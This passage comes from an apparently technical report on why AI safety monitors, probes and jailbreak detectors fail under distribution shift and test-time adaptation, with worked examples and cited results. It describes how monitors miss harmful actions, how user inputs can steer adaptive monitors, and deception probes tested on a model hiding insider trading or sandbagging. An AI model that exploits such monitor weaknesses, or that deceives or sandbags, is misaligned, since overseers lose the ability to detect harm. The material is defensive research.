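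In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) used census data to measure how a missing feature affects accuracy. They trained a model on West Virginia data to predict whether a person has a job, and left education out of its inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, and the model's accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. When they added education and refitted the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. They knew which feature to add because they had left it out themselves, but an operator would have to guess which one was missing.

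### When the hidden feature leaves traces

The database example is a worst case because the change of machines left no trace in the commands. Suppose instead that 60% of commands on test machines are deletions, compared with 20% on production machines, and that the harmful commands are the deletions on production machines. In the source data, 10% of commands ran on production machines, so 56% of all commands were deletions, and 3.6% of those deletions were harmful.

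In deployment, the share of deletions falls to 36%. If r is the new share of commands on production machines,

0.2r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.36

so r is 60%. Harmful deletions are now 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%, of all commands, which means that one deletion in three is harmful. The operator learns this without any deployment labels and without seeing which machine ran a single deployment command.

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, prove the general result. They assume that hidden subgroups u, such as types of machine, become more or less common while everything within each subgroup stays the same. If the source data record the subgroup, then

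q(y|x) ∝ Σᵤ p(y|x, u) · p(u|x) · q(u)/p(u)

and the operator can estimate the ratios q(u)/p(u) from unlabeled inputs, in the same way as class shares under label shift. If the source data don't record the subgroup, they need two substitutes. One is a noisy proxy for it, such as a patient's region as a proxy for income. The other is a set of intermediate descriptions, like a physician's notes, that link the inputs to the label. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) studies proxies too weak to tell all the subgroups apart, and makes up for this with labeled data from several source domains.

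The standard corrections fail on the deletion example. An operator who assumed covariate shift would still believe that 3.6% of deletions are harmful. An operator who assumed label shift would get an impossible prevalence of about −43%, because deletions became rarer even though harm became more common. *When Shift Happens* (2025) makes the general point that a change in one unobserved variable can produce label shift, covariate shift and concept shift at once.

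Even the right probability doesn't separate the harmful deletions from the harmless ones. If all errors count equally, the best monitor still passes every deletion and misclassifies about 12% of commands. But knowing that one deletion in three is harmful is a good reason to have a person review deletions.

Under label shift, too, an operator may be able to estimate how many commands are harmful without being able to tell which ones. Suppose that a monitor rates 40% of harmful commands and 20% of benign ones as risky, and that these rates haven't changed. If it rates 26% of deployment commands as risky, the usual formula gives a prevalence of 30%. Only 46% of the commands rated risky are harmful, as are 24% of the others. Both shares are below half, so the rule with the fewest errors passes every command, including all the harmful ones. If the monitor's only input is the database command,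 the operator can't even estimate the prevalence, because harmful and benign runs give it the same input.

### Two features that always agreed

The source data can also leave it unclear which part of a monitor's input matters, even when the input contains everything the monitor needs. Suppose that every harmful command in the source data touched stored passwords and came from a new account, while no benign command did either. A monitor that relied on either feature alone would classify the source data perfectly. In deployment, some commands from long-standing accounts touch passwords and some from new accounts don't, so exactly one of the two features is present in a share s of commands.

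Here the unlabeled data show that something has changed, because they contain combinations that never occurred before, and they also show how large s is. But both the unlabeled data and the labeled source data would be the same whether touching passwords makes a command harmful or coming from a new account does.

Wherever the features disagree, the two worlds assign opposite labels, so any verdict is wrong in exactly one of them. For every rule, therefore,

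error in the password world + error in the new-account world ≥ s

and at least one of these errors is s/2 or more. If the features disagree on 20% of commands, a monitor that follows passwords has an error of 0% in one world and 20% in the other. A monitor that flips a coin on those commands has an expected error of 10% in both. No rule can guarantee less than 10%, however much unlabeled data the operator collects.

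The guarantee is worse if harm might also require both features, or if either one alone might be enough. There are then four possible worlds, and whatever fixed verdicts a monitor gives to the two new combinations, both verdicts are wrong in one of those worlds. The monitor's error in that world is s.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) describe an extreme version in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. The source examples lie in two opposite quarters of a square and the deployment examples lie in the other two. Either coordinate predicts the source labels perfectly, but the two predictions disagree on every deployment example. A learner that picks the wrong coordinate is wrong about all of them, and the available data can't show which coordinate is right. The example satisfies covariate shift but not overlap.

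### Keeping both rules and asking for a label

Standard training settles on one rule, usually the easiest to learn. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes learning several rules and choosing among them later. Its method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads, that each make their own prediction. Every head has to fit the source labels. On the unlabeled deployment data, training also pushes the heads' predictions toward statistical independence. Rewarding disagreement wouldn't work as well, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would be using the same feature. An optional term in the training loss keeps each head's mix of predictions close to an assumed class mix, so that a head can't put everything in one class.

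The operator then labels the deployment examples on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In the source data, every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The new photographs mixed birds and backgrounds. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was 82.4% accurate, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary two-network ensemble. DivDis used 16 labels by default, but in tasks of this type it did better with four labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. In another task, each image combined a handwritten digit with a picture of a car or truck, and one label was enough to identify the better head.

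The method isn't always the best choice. On a dataset of celebrity faces where the misleading feature didn't match the label perfectly, it was 55.0% accurate on the hardest group, while the best competing method reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels.

For a safety monitor, the most useful part may be choosing what to label. If two candidate rules disagree on one exchange in a thousand, a reviewer sampling at random would read about a thousand exchanges to find one that helps choose between them. Reviewing only the disagreements avoids this. A single label is enough only if one of the rules is always right. If the better rule is right on 80% of the disagreements and the other on 20%, the majority of five labels would favor the better rule about 94% of the time. It is also possible that no head has learned the correct rule.

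Sometimes the operator can choose a head without any deployment labels. In the digit and vehicle task, Lee and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions each head relied on, which showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. A developer who knows that the vehicle matters can use that knowledge in place of a label and pick the right head from a single source image.

### Features that training removes

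Some adaptation methods can create a missing feature. They learn a representation in which source and deployment examples look alike, so that a classifier fitted to one might also work on the other. The best-known is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). It trains its features both to predict the source labels and to increase the error of a second classifier, which is trained to distinguish source examples from deployment examples.

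People usually justify this training with the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, because the training reduces two of the bound's terms, the source error and the measurable difference between the two sets of inputs. But the remaining term, λ, depends on deployment labels and can grow while the other two shrink.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how badly this can fail. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are harmful. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are harmful. A monitor that flags everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors on either.

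Now suppose the representation adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive one. Source and deployment inputs are then both spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But harmful inputs are above 0.5 in the source data and below 0.5 in deployment. A value of 0.8 could come from −0.2, a harmful source input, or from 1.8, a benign deployment input. Any classifier that uses the new feature is right about each value in one setting and wrong about it in the other, so its error rates in the two settings add up to 100%. If it fits the source data perfectly, it is wrong about every deployment example. This happens because the representation discards the sign of the original input, which the monitor needed.

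A change in prevalence causes further trouble. Zhao and colleagues prove that

source error + deployment error ≥ ½ · ( d(labels) − d(features) )²

whenever d(labels) is at least as large as d(features). Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between source and deployment, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If prevalence rises from 10% to 30% and the features match perfectly, the two errors must add up to at least 2.3%.

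A simpler argument gives a stronger result in this case. When the features match perfectly, the monitor flags the same share of examples in source and deployment. Its error in each setting is at least the gap between that share and the share that is actually harmful, so the two errors add up to at least 20%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always tight. In their counterexample, the bound is zero because half of the examples in each setting are harmful.

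Perfect matching is especially dangerous when harm is rare. Suppose prevalence rises from 0.1% in the source data to 1% in deployment. A monitor with no errors on the source data flags 0.1% of source examples, and perfect matching makes it flag 0.1% of deployment examples too. It can therefore catch at most a tenth of the harm in deployment, yet its overall error could be as low as 0.9%.

Experiments show related failures. When Zhao and colleagues used DANN to transfer digit recognition between three image collections, accuracy on the new images peaked within ten training iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source images kept rising. Cai and colleagues found that DANN did no better than ordinary training at classifying land use in newer satellite images. It reduced the losses from a changed mix of features but increased those from a changed relationship between features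 and labels.

Covariate shift can hold for the full input and fail for the representation, as with the averaged activations of long prompts. Johansson and colleagues show that only a representation that keeps every input distinct avoids this failure under every possible shift, but such a representation can't create overlap where there was none. Their bound on deployment error has three parts: a reweighted source error, a penalty for deployment examples where source data are scarce, and the extra loss from information that the representation discarded. An operator can estimate the first two without deployment labels, but not the third.

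They also argue that matching the two distributions is stricter than necessary, and that it is enough for the source data to cover everything in deployment. To test this, they used all ten handwritten digits as source data and removed some of the digits from the deployment data. A classifier trained only on the source should handle this easily, but DANN got steadily worse as they removed more digits. But when they kept DANN's features and refitted only the final classifier on deployment labels, it did almost as well as a model trained entirely on those labels. The features still contained the information needed to classify the digits, so the main damage in this experiment was to how the source-trained classifier used it.

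Matching can also work well. In earlier studies that moved from plain handwritten digits to digits printed over photographs, accuracy was above 55% with source data alone, above 80% with unlabeled target images and above 95% with target labels. A representation can safely ignore the background in that task because the researchers added it at random to digits that kept their labels. Nobody can guarantee that an unknown change in the requests a safety monitor receives is also safe to ignore.

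### Matching features class by class

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, reply to the objection about prevalence. They look for a representation in which each class has the same distribution of features in both settings:

q(φ|y) = p(φ|y)

This assumption is label shift applied to the learned features instead of the raw input. For example, two collections of handwritten digits may look different as images while the outlines of the digits look the same. The method estimates how the class shares have changed, using the same kind of equations as Lipton and colleagues, and weights the source examples accordingly. It then matches the deployment features to the weighted source features. If the assumption holds, the source and deployment errors add up to at most twice the error on the worst class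 in the source data.

On 100 digit-recognition tasks with different class shares, the weighted version of DANN beat the original every time, by an average of 6.55 percentage points. The gains were largest where the class shares differed most, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that ignoring class shares was a flaw in the older methods.

But weighting doesn't help with swapped labels. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, half of the examples in each setting are harmful, so the estimated weights are all 1. The weighted method would therefore accept the same representation and misclassify every deployment example. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching is enough if the features form separate regions, each containing the same single class in source and deployment. But without labels, an operator can't check which class each region contains in deployment.

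### A feature that the probe has but doesn't use well

A monitor that fails in deployment may be reading the right feature and giving it too little weight. The error floor is then no obstacle, because a better monitor exists for the same representation. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a clear example in probes that detect deception by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. They trained the probes on role-play scenarios in which the model had a chance to lie, then tested them on three other datasets:

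- *Insider Trading Report*: the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information.
- *Insider Trading Confirm*: the model has already hidden this, and someone asks it to confirm that it used no such information.
- *Sandbagging*: the model follows an instruction to do badly on purpose at some tasks.

The 100 directions along which the source activations varied most, known as principal components, contained the information needed to detect deception in the target datasets. A probe trained on each target dataset using only these directions had an AUROC of 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 on held-out examples. The source-trained probe had access to the full activations but reached only 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606.

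They then looked for a small set of directions on which a source-trained probe would transfer. One method added directions one at a time, choosing whichever most improved AUROC on labeled target examples, and stopped after 8 to 15 directions on average. The probe's weights still came from the source data.

The other method used no target data. The language model GPT-5-mini read the source examples at the two extremes of each direction, described how they differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No direction scored above 6. The researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs. One of these contrasted denying or deflecting with giving specific details.

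| Probe | What the target labels were for | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-trained, full activations | Nothing | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source-trained, directions chosen by GPT-5-mini | Nothing | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source-trained, directions chosen by search | Choosing directions | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target-trained | Fitting weights | 0.936 | 0.869 |

GPT-5-mini's choices closed 78% of the gap between the source-trained probe and the search on Insider Trading Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging. The source-trained probe already did well on Insider Trading Confirm, so we can learn little about the methods from it. Choosing the directions that the source probe weighted most heavily worked no better than using the full activations, so the probe's weights were a poor guide to which directions would transfer.

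These results suggest that a probe can improve without new labels when the feature is already present. The successful label-free method relied on a language model's general knowledge of what deception looks like and used no unlabeled deployment data, so the results don't show that such data can improve a probe. An operator with no labels also couldn't have known whether the improvement would be large, as on Insider Trading Report, or small, as on Sandbagging.

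Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that their study is limited. It covers one language model and one source dataset, which had only 231 examples after they removed the ambiguous ones. They took activations from a layer that earlier research had found to transfer best between domains, so at least one choice depended on outside labels. They measured only AUROC, which doesn't show whether a threshold set on the source data would still work.

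### How to tell which problem it is

The problems in this section need different remedies. To avoid wasting effort on the wrong one, an operator can label some deployment examples, fit a new classifier to them using the monitor's existing representation, and measure the classifier's error on held-out examples.

| Problem | Unlabeled data | New classifier, same representation | What the operator needs |
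|---|---|---|---|
| The input lacks a feature | May look unchanged | Still does badly | A new input |
| Two features always agreed in the source data | Contain new combinations | Does well | Labels where the candidate rules disagree |
| Training removed a feature | May look perfectly matched | Still does badly, but a classifier on the original input does well | A refit from the original input |
| The monitor gives a feature the wrong weight | Often look different | Does well | A refit, or a better choice of directions |

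A bad result doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because the new classifier may be too simple or trained on too few labels. The operator can check by asking reviewers to judge the same examples twice, first with only the monitor's input and then with the full context. If they often change their minds, the context contains information the monitor needs. In the database example, reviewers would change their minds when they saw the machine's name.

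The operator can check the source data for an early warning. If identical inputs have different labels, as with the command that was harmful 5% of the time, the operator knows where errors could rise, but not whether they will. This check finds nothing if the source data include no examples from production machines.

Cai and colleagues offer a more precise diagnosis for operators who have enough deployment labels to evaluate a monitor but not enough to train one. Their method compares the monitor's error before and after the shift, giving the most weight to inputs that are common in both settings. This separates the rise in error caused by a changed relationship between inputs and labels from the rise caused by a changed mix of inputs. For the database command, the whole rise from 5% to 40% comes from a changed relationship. A new policy on what counts as harmful would produce the same diagnosis,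 but in that case refitting the monitor on new labels would solve the problem.

A refit may not need many labels. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, converted table rows into text and used a language model's embeddings of that text as features. The embeddings alone didn't reliably make models more robust, but models trained on them adapted well with as few as 32 labeled examples from the new setting. If a row doesn't record which machine ran a command, its embedding can't supply that information, so embeddings make the error floor easier to approach but don't lower it.

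Adding a missing input can take little work if old records contain it. If the company's logs include the name of the machine that ran each source command, the developers can add the names to the labeled examples and refit the monitor, and all the old labels remain valid. Otherwise, the developers have to collect new labeled examples that include the machine's name. Until they have done so, the safest course is to send every run of the command to someone who can look up which machine ran it.

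## What does test-time adaptation assume about the data it learns from?

Labels for deployment data are slow to arrive, so an operator may want the monitor to learn from live traffic without them. Test-time adaptation changes a deployed model using only the unlabeled data it receives. Most methods come from image recognition. Each replaces the missing labels with something the operator can compute, such as a feature's average or the model's own confidence, and helps only if that substitute is a good guide to the true labels. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) calls the question of when and why these methods work an open theoretical problem.

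### Re-estimating normalization statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each feature z to

(z − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation. A trained network normally keeps using the values from the source data. AdaBN, one of the simplest adaptation methods, recomputes them from deployment data and leaves the weights alone. If a new camera lowers a feature by 2 in every image, the mean also falls by 2, and the subtraction cancels the change. This works even if no source image looks like the new ones, so AdaBN can help where importance weighting can't.

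AdaBN assumes that changes in a feature's mean and spread are unrelated to the labels. This is false when the class proportions change, because the classes have different means. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) illustrates this with four normally distributed classes. After the inputs shift, recentering the data restores the classifier's original performance if the classes are still equally common.

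A change in prevalence can make an adapted monitor miss most attacks. In the first section's bell-curve example, benign exchanges have a mean score of 0 and harmful ones a mean of 3.17, so a threshold of 2.33 catches 80% of attacks. Suppose the monitor normalizes its score with AdaBN, and an attack campaign raises prevalence from 0.1% to 20%. The mean score rises from about 0 to 0.63 and the standard deviation from about 1 to 1.61. AdaBN removes both changes, which has the same effect as raising the original threshold to 4.37. The monitor then catches only 11% of attacks, while an unadapted one would still catch 80%.

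Language models generally use layer normalization instead, which computes the mean and standard deviation from a single token's own features, so there are no stored source values to replace. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) adapts such models by matching each feature's whole distribution to its source distribution. Applied to a monitor's final score, this would hold the flag rate at its source value, as perfect feature matching does. An operator could also restandardize the activations that a probe takes as input, which is mainly relevant when the monitored model is replaced.

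### Minimizing entropy

The entropy of a prediction measures how uncertain it is. If a monitor gives an exchange a probability p of being harmful, the entropy is

H = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

which is highest at 50% and zero when the monitor is certain. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed adapting a network by making its predictions less uncertain. Their method, also called Tent, recomputes the normalization statistics on each batch of deployment data. It then adjusts a scale and a shift for each feature to reduce the batch's average entropy. These adjustable values make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and each adjustment takes effect from the next batch.

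Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions are more often correct, which they confirmed on corrupted images. The method therefore relies on confident predictions being right often enough to guide uncertain ones.

A simplified monitor shows how this can go wrong. Let z be its raw score, with p = σ(z), and suppose adaptation can only change a constant added to every score. Each exchange then pushes the constant by an amount proportional to

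z·p·(1 − p)

This has the same sign as z, so an exchange that the monitor already classifies as benign lowers all scores, and one that it classifies as harmful raises them all.

Suppose benign exchanges have a score of −3 (a 5% probability of harm) and harmful ones a score of 2 (88%). Each benign exchange pushes the constant down with a strength of 0.136, and each harmful one pushes it up with a strength of 0.210. If less than about a quarter of the traffic is harmful, the constant keeps falling until the harmful exchanges also have negative scores. From then on, the harmful exchanges push the constant down too, and the monitor becomes more and more confident that everything is benign.

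Real networks can collapse in a similar way. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that some noisy examples with large gradients can make a network assign every input to the same class. The paper's method, SAR, filters out some of these examples and looks for weights that are less sensitive to the rest.

### Self-training on the monitor's own verdicts

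Self-training treats the model's own predictions as labels and refits the model to them. Many versions keep only the confident predictions, but a simple one-dimensional version is enough to show what the method assumes about its data.

In the source data, benign scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and harmful scores between 5 and 7. The threshold is 3, midway between the two means. In each round of self-training, the monitor labels the deployment traffic using its current threshold, then moves the threshold to the midpoint between the mean scores of the flagged and unflagged exchanges.

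Suppose every score rises by 2.5 and 10% of exchanges are harmful. At the old threshold, the monitor now flags a quarter of benign exchanges. The first round raises the threshold to 3.56, just above the highest benign score, and the second raises it to 5.5, midway between the classes. After these two rounds, which use no labels, the monitor makes no errors.

Suppose the scores haven't risen, but a third of the benign traffic comes from a company that trains security staff, whose questions score between 2 and 4. A threshold of 4.5 would classify everything correctly, but self-training moves the threshold from 3 to 2.5, then 2.17 and 1.98, and it settles at about 1.88. The false-positive rate doubles from 17% to 33%, because the monitor flags all of the company's questions instead of half. The same thing happens even if the threshold starts at 4.5.

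The unlabeled scores have two gaps, one on each side of the company's questions, and the scores don't show which gap separates harmful exchanges from benign ones. Self-training moves the threshold into the wrong gap. The monitor's verdicts may even look more trustworthy afterwards, because the threshold no longer splits a group of similar exchanges.

The successful example also needs harm to be fairly common. If only 1% of exchanges are harmful, most of what the old threshold flags after the rise in scores is benign, so the mean score of the flagged exchanges is too low. Self-training then lowers the threshold to about 2.62 instead of moving it into the wide gap that still separates benign from harmful scores, and the false-positive rate rises from 25% to 44%.

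### Training on an auxiliary task

Test-time training requires a change to the original training. The network learns its main task together with an auxiliary task whose labels come from the input, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. The two tasks share part of the network. During deployment, this shared part continues to train on the auxiliary task, using new images.

The hope is that features which improve on the auxiliary task also improve on the main one. For a small training step of size η,

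change in main loss ≈ −η · (gradient of main loss · gradient of auxiliary loss)

An adaptation step helps if the inner product of the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses is positive. The operator can check this on source data but not in deployment, because the gradient of the main loss depends on the missing labels. Wang and colleagues note that too much progress on an auxiliary task can interfere with the main one.

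For a text classifier, the auxiliary task could be predicting hidden words. This might help a monitor detect a harmful request that uses new slang, if it would have flagged the same request in familiar words. But it wouldn't train the monitor to flag a new kind of harmful request, because predicting a request's words doesn't depend on what the requester intends to do.

### Which shifts do these methods correct?

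Most of the evidence that these methods work comes from corrupted images, such as photographs with added noise or blur. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten methods on many kinds of shift and found that methods that help on corrupted images could be very harmful on other shifts. The table gives its error rates alongside earlier ones from Wang and colleagues.

| Shift | No adaptation | New normalization statistics | Tent | Test-time training |
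|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images (2020 results) | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% | 17.5% |
| Corrupted images (2023 results) | 44.3% | 27.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Strong label shift (2023 results) | 7.8% | 77.8% | 76.3% | – |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers (2020 results) | 71.3% | – | 79.8% | – |

Noise or blur doesn't change what is in a photograph, and it probably affects the features of different classes in similar ways. These conditions favor replacing the normalization statistics, the step that produced most of Tent's gain in the 2020 results. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) offers a related explanation, that successful adaptation reduces the shift to a simple rescaling of the features' means and covariances.

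Under strong label shift, the original model was wrong only 7.8% of the time, so there was little to repair. AdaBN's new normalization statistics adjusted for the changed class mix as if it were irrelevant to the task, which removed information the model needed. Tent recomputes the same statistics, which probably explains why it failed almost as badly. Lipton and colleagues designed their prevalence corrections for this kind of shift, and an operator who applied AdaBN instead would do far worse than one who did nothing.

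The digit results show that the benefit of adaptation depends heavily on how accurate the model is to begin with. When Wang and colleagues adapted in the opposite direction, from house numbers to handwritten digits, Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0%. A model's confident predictions can guide adaptation when it is right 82% of the time, but when it is wrong 71% of the time, adapting to them mostly reinforces its mistakes.

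According to the 2023 survey, studies also frequently choose settings such as the learning rate by searching on the test data, which an operator without labels can't do. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared ways of choosing these settings. Approaches that used no test labels worked reasonably well in most scenarios, but only approaches with some supervision, either a few labeled test examples or the pretraining data, were consistently good. The one adaptation method that was robust to the choice of settings reset the model to its original state at every step.

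*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* reports a more optimistic result. Measuring how often adapted models agree with one another made it possible to select, without test labels, a model whose accuracy on corrupted images was within 1 percentage point of the best. But adaptation was already likely to work on corrupted images.

Recent benchmarks cover more kinds of data and more practical constraints. *Tempora* (2026) evaluates nine methods, including AdaBN and Tent, and accounts for how long they take. It uses corrupted images in randomly drawn batches and resets the model between types of corruption, so it doesn't test months of adaptation to a changing stream. *WiTTA-Bench* compares 20 methods on WiFi sensing when the environment, person or device changes. *BoTTA* (2025) tests adaptation on small devices and argues that earlier benchmarks neglect cases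 where only some categories appear. *The Illusion of Progress?* examines adaptation of models that combine images and text, and criticizes earlier research on this for duplicated baseline results and inconsistent experimental settings. None of the four is a benchmark for safety monitors.

### Why monitoring is a hard case

The data that safety monitors see violates several of these assumptions at once. If 0.1% of exchanges are harmful, about 94% of random batches of 64 exchanges contain no harmful ones. A method that adapts to such a batch learns only about benign traffic, and if it also assumes that both classes are present, it has to treat some benign exchanges as harmful.

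Traffic doesn't arrive in random batches. One customer may run the same script thousands of times, or many users may try the same attack on the day somebody posts it. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) warns that when the examples in a batch are too alike, minimizing entropy can silently degrade a model. It proposes adjusting only the model's outputs, one batch at a time, so that a bad batch leaves the parameters unchanged.

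Larger batches only partly solve this. In *Learning to Adapt to Online Streams with Distribution Shifts* (2023), Tent did worse on most streams with batches of 10 than with larger ones. The paper suggests that Tent also needs each batch to come from one domain, so if the traffic changes quickly, a batch large enough for good statistics will mix several kinds of input. Test-time training was more robust to fast changes, probably because it adapts to one example at a time. *UniTTA* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 36 scenarios built from combinations of class imbalance and correlated data. These scenarios are closer to a monitor's situation than randomly drawn corrupted images are.

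Users can also influence what an adaptive monitor learns, because they choose the inputs it adapts to. Those inputs affect how it judges later ones, including other people's. Benchmarks of corrupted images don't test for this influence.

If adaptation goes wrong, the operator may not notice. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) points out that adapted models sometimes collapse to near-zero accuracy, often without warning, and proposes alarms to detect such failures.

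### Tests on toxicity classifiers

Few researchers have tested these methods on classifiers that do a monitor's job. The best-studied dataset is CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic online comments. In the training data, toxicity correlates with mentions of certain demographic groups, so a classifier can learn to treat a mention as a sign of toxicity. Researchers therefore group the comments by demographic mention and toxicity, and report accuracy on the group where the classifier is least accurate.

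Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, compared several methods on this task, using a small language model:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.4% |
| Tent | 55.4% |
| SAR | 55.4% |
| SHOT | 13.9% |
| Causal trimming | 71.8% |

Liu and colleagues chose every method's settings using test labels, so these results are optimistic. Even so, Tent and SAR matched the unadapted classifier to two decimal places, which suggests that their best settings changed almost nothing. A classifier that relies on a misleading feature can make confident errors, and minimizing entropy doesn't correct them. SHOT also rewards predictions spread evenly over the classes. This may explain its collapse if most comments are harmless, though Liu and colleagues don't test that explanation.

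Causal trimming, the researchers' own method, adds to each comment short sentences that mention demographic groups, finds the direction in which the classifier's representation changes most, and removes that direction. The method uses unlabeled comments, but most of its advantage probably comes from knowing in advance that demographic mentions shouldn't matter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it requires this kind of prior knowledge.

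Earlier results on CivilComments were also modest. In *Addressing Distribution Shift at Test Time in Pre-trained Language Models*, Singh and Ortega (2022) generated paraphrases of each comment and trained the classifier to make confident, consistent predictions about them. This raised worst-group accuracy from 53.7% to at most 55.3%, and adapting took 10 seconds per comment. More generally, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2022) added realistic unlabeled data to eight datasets in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* and found that many methods, including self-training, did no better than training on labeled data alone.

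### A jailbreak detector that retrains itself

The strongest evidence for adapting a monitor comes from *JailbreaksOverTime* by Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), who collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones, dated from February to December 2023. They used human labels from the first month to train a 3-billion-parameter language model to detect jailbreaks, then retrained it every week on its own predictions.

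At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector that never retrained caught 95.8% of jailbreaks. Weekly self-training raised this to 99.7%, the same rate as retraining on human labels for every prompt. Piet and colleagues attribute the success to slow drift. Each week's jailbreaks were similar enough to earlier ones that the detector labeled nearly all of them correctly and could then learn from what was new in them.

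This result is impressive, but the conditions were favorable. About 17% of the prompts were jailbreaks, far more than most monitors receive. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, which the researchers sampled according to their popularity on a website and combined with different harmful questions. Much of the drift therefore came from known templates becoming more or less popular. Piet and colleagues also assume that a prompt's correct label never changes and that attackers don't try to evade the detector. Comparing detectors at a fixed false-positive rate requires labels, so the experiment doesn't show that an operator could find the right threshold without them.

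Their other experiments are less encouraging for activation probes. When they froze the language model and trained only a classifier on top, which is close to a probe, self-training lowered the true-positive rate from 96.4% to 95.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Retraining on human labels raised it to 99.9%, so the frozen representation contained the information the classifier needed, and the self-generated labels were the problem. The drop is only weak evidence that self-training does harm, because the researchers ran this experiment once and the full model's results before adaptation had a margin of error of 2 points.

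Self-training also depended on how good the initial detector was. When only the first week of data had human labels, self-training raised the true-positive rate from 95.5% to 97.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, but lowered it from 98.0% to 97.5% at a false-positive rate of 1%. After self-training, the detector could no longer reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

New types of attack were a bigger problem. The self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of successful jailbreaks made with two automated methods that weren't in the dataset. Piet and colleagues caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks by testing suspicious prompts directly. Their test replaces the harmful question in a prompt with ten others and checks whether a language model answers them. It doesn't need human labels for each prompt, but it does get new evidence about them, because a template that makes a model answer many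 different harmful questions is very likely to be a jailbreak.

### Repairs that use some labels

Other recent systems for updating safety classifiers use more than unlabeled traffic. *JailDAM* (2025), a jailbreak detector for models that handle images and text, updates a memory during use but builds that memory from written safety guidelines. *LiSA* (2026) leaves the original classifier unchanged and updates a set of policies from users' reports of its mistakes. These reports are labels, although they may be sparse and wrong.

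In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) use unlabeled traffic to decide when a repair is needed and labeled examples to make the repair. They add small probes to an existing safety classifier to estimate whether each of its verdicts is wrong, and reverse the verdicts that probably are. When these estimates suggest that the traffic has changed, the system obtains labels for some new examples and refits the probes. It then tests the new probes on separate labeled examples, and accepts them only if they miss at most slightly more harmful content, and block at most slightly more harmless content, than before the traffic changed.

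They tested this on Llama Guard 3 by introducing ten kinds of harm that were absent from the probes' training data, ten times each. The system restored the earlier standard within its labeling budget in 79 of the 100 cases. In the others, the next step was to fine-tune the classifier itself. The labels came from another language model, GPT-5-Nano, so the result measures agreement with how that model applies the policy. Its labels matched human labels fairly well, but an operator using it would still depend on its accuracy for new kinds of harm.

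## What if the monitored model is replaced?

An activation probe can go wrong even if users keep sending the same requests. Companies often fine-tune, compress or replace the language model behind a product, and the new version computes different hidden states from the same text. A text classifier that reads only the user's prompt avoids this problem because its input stays the same.

### Old labels for new hidden states

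In this kind of shift, the prompts x and their labels y stay the same, and only the representation φ(x) changes. The operator can therefore run the old labeled prompts through the new model. Each prompt gets a new hidden state and keeps its old label, so the operator gets labeled examples from deployment without labeling anything new.

The impossibility results don't apply to an operator with stored prompts, because they concern people who have labels only for source inputs and must guess the rest. This operator can directly estimate the probability of harm given the new hidden state, or fit a new probe from scratch. Shire and Kim fitted new probes for comparison, and these separated harmful from benign prompts about as well as the originals had before the update, with a median change in AUROC of +0.002.

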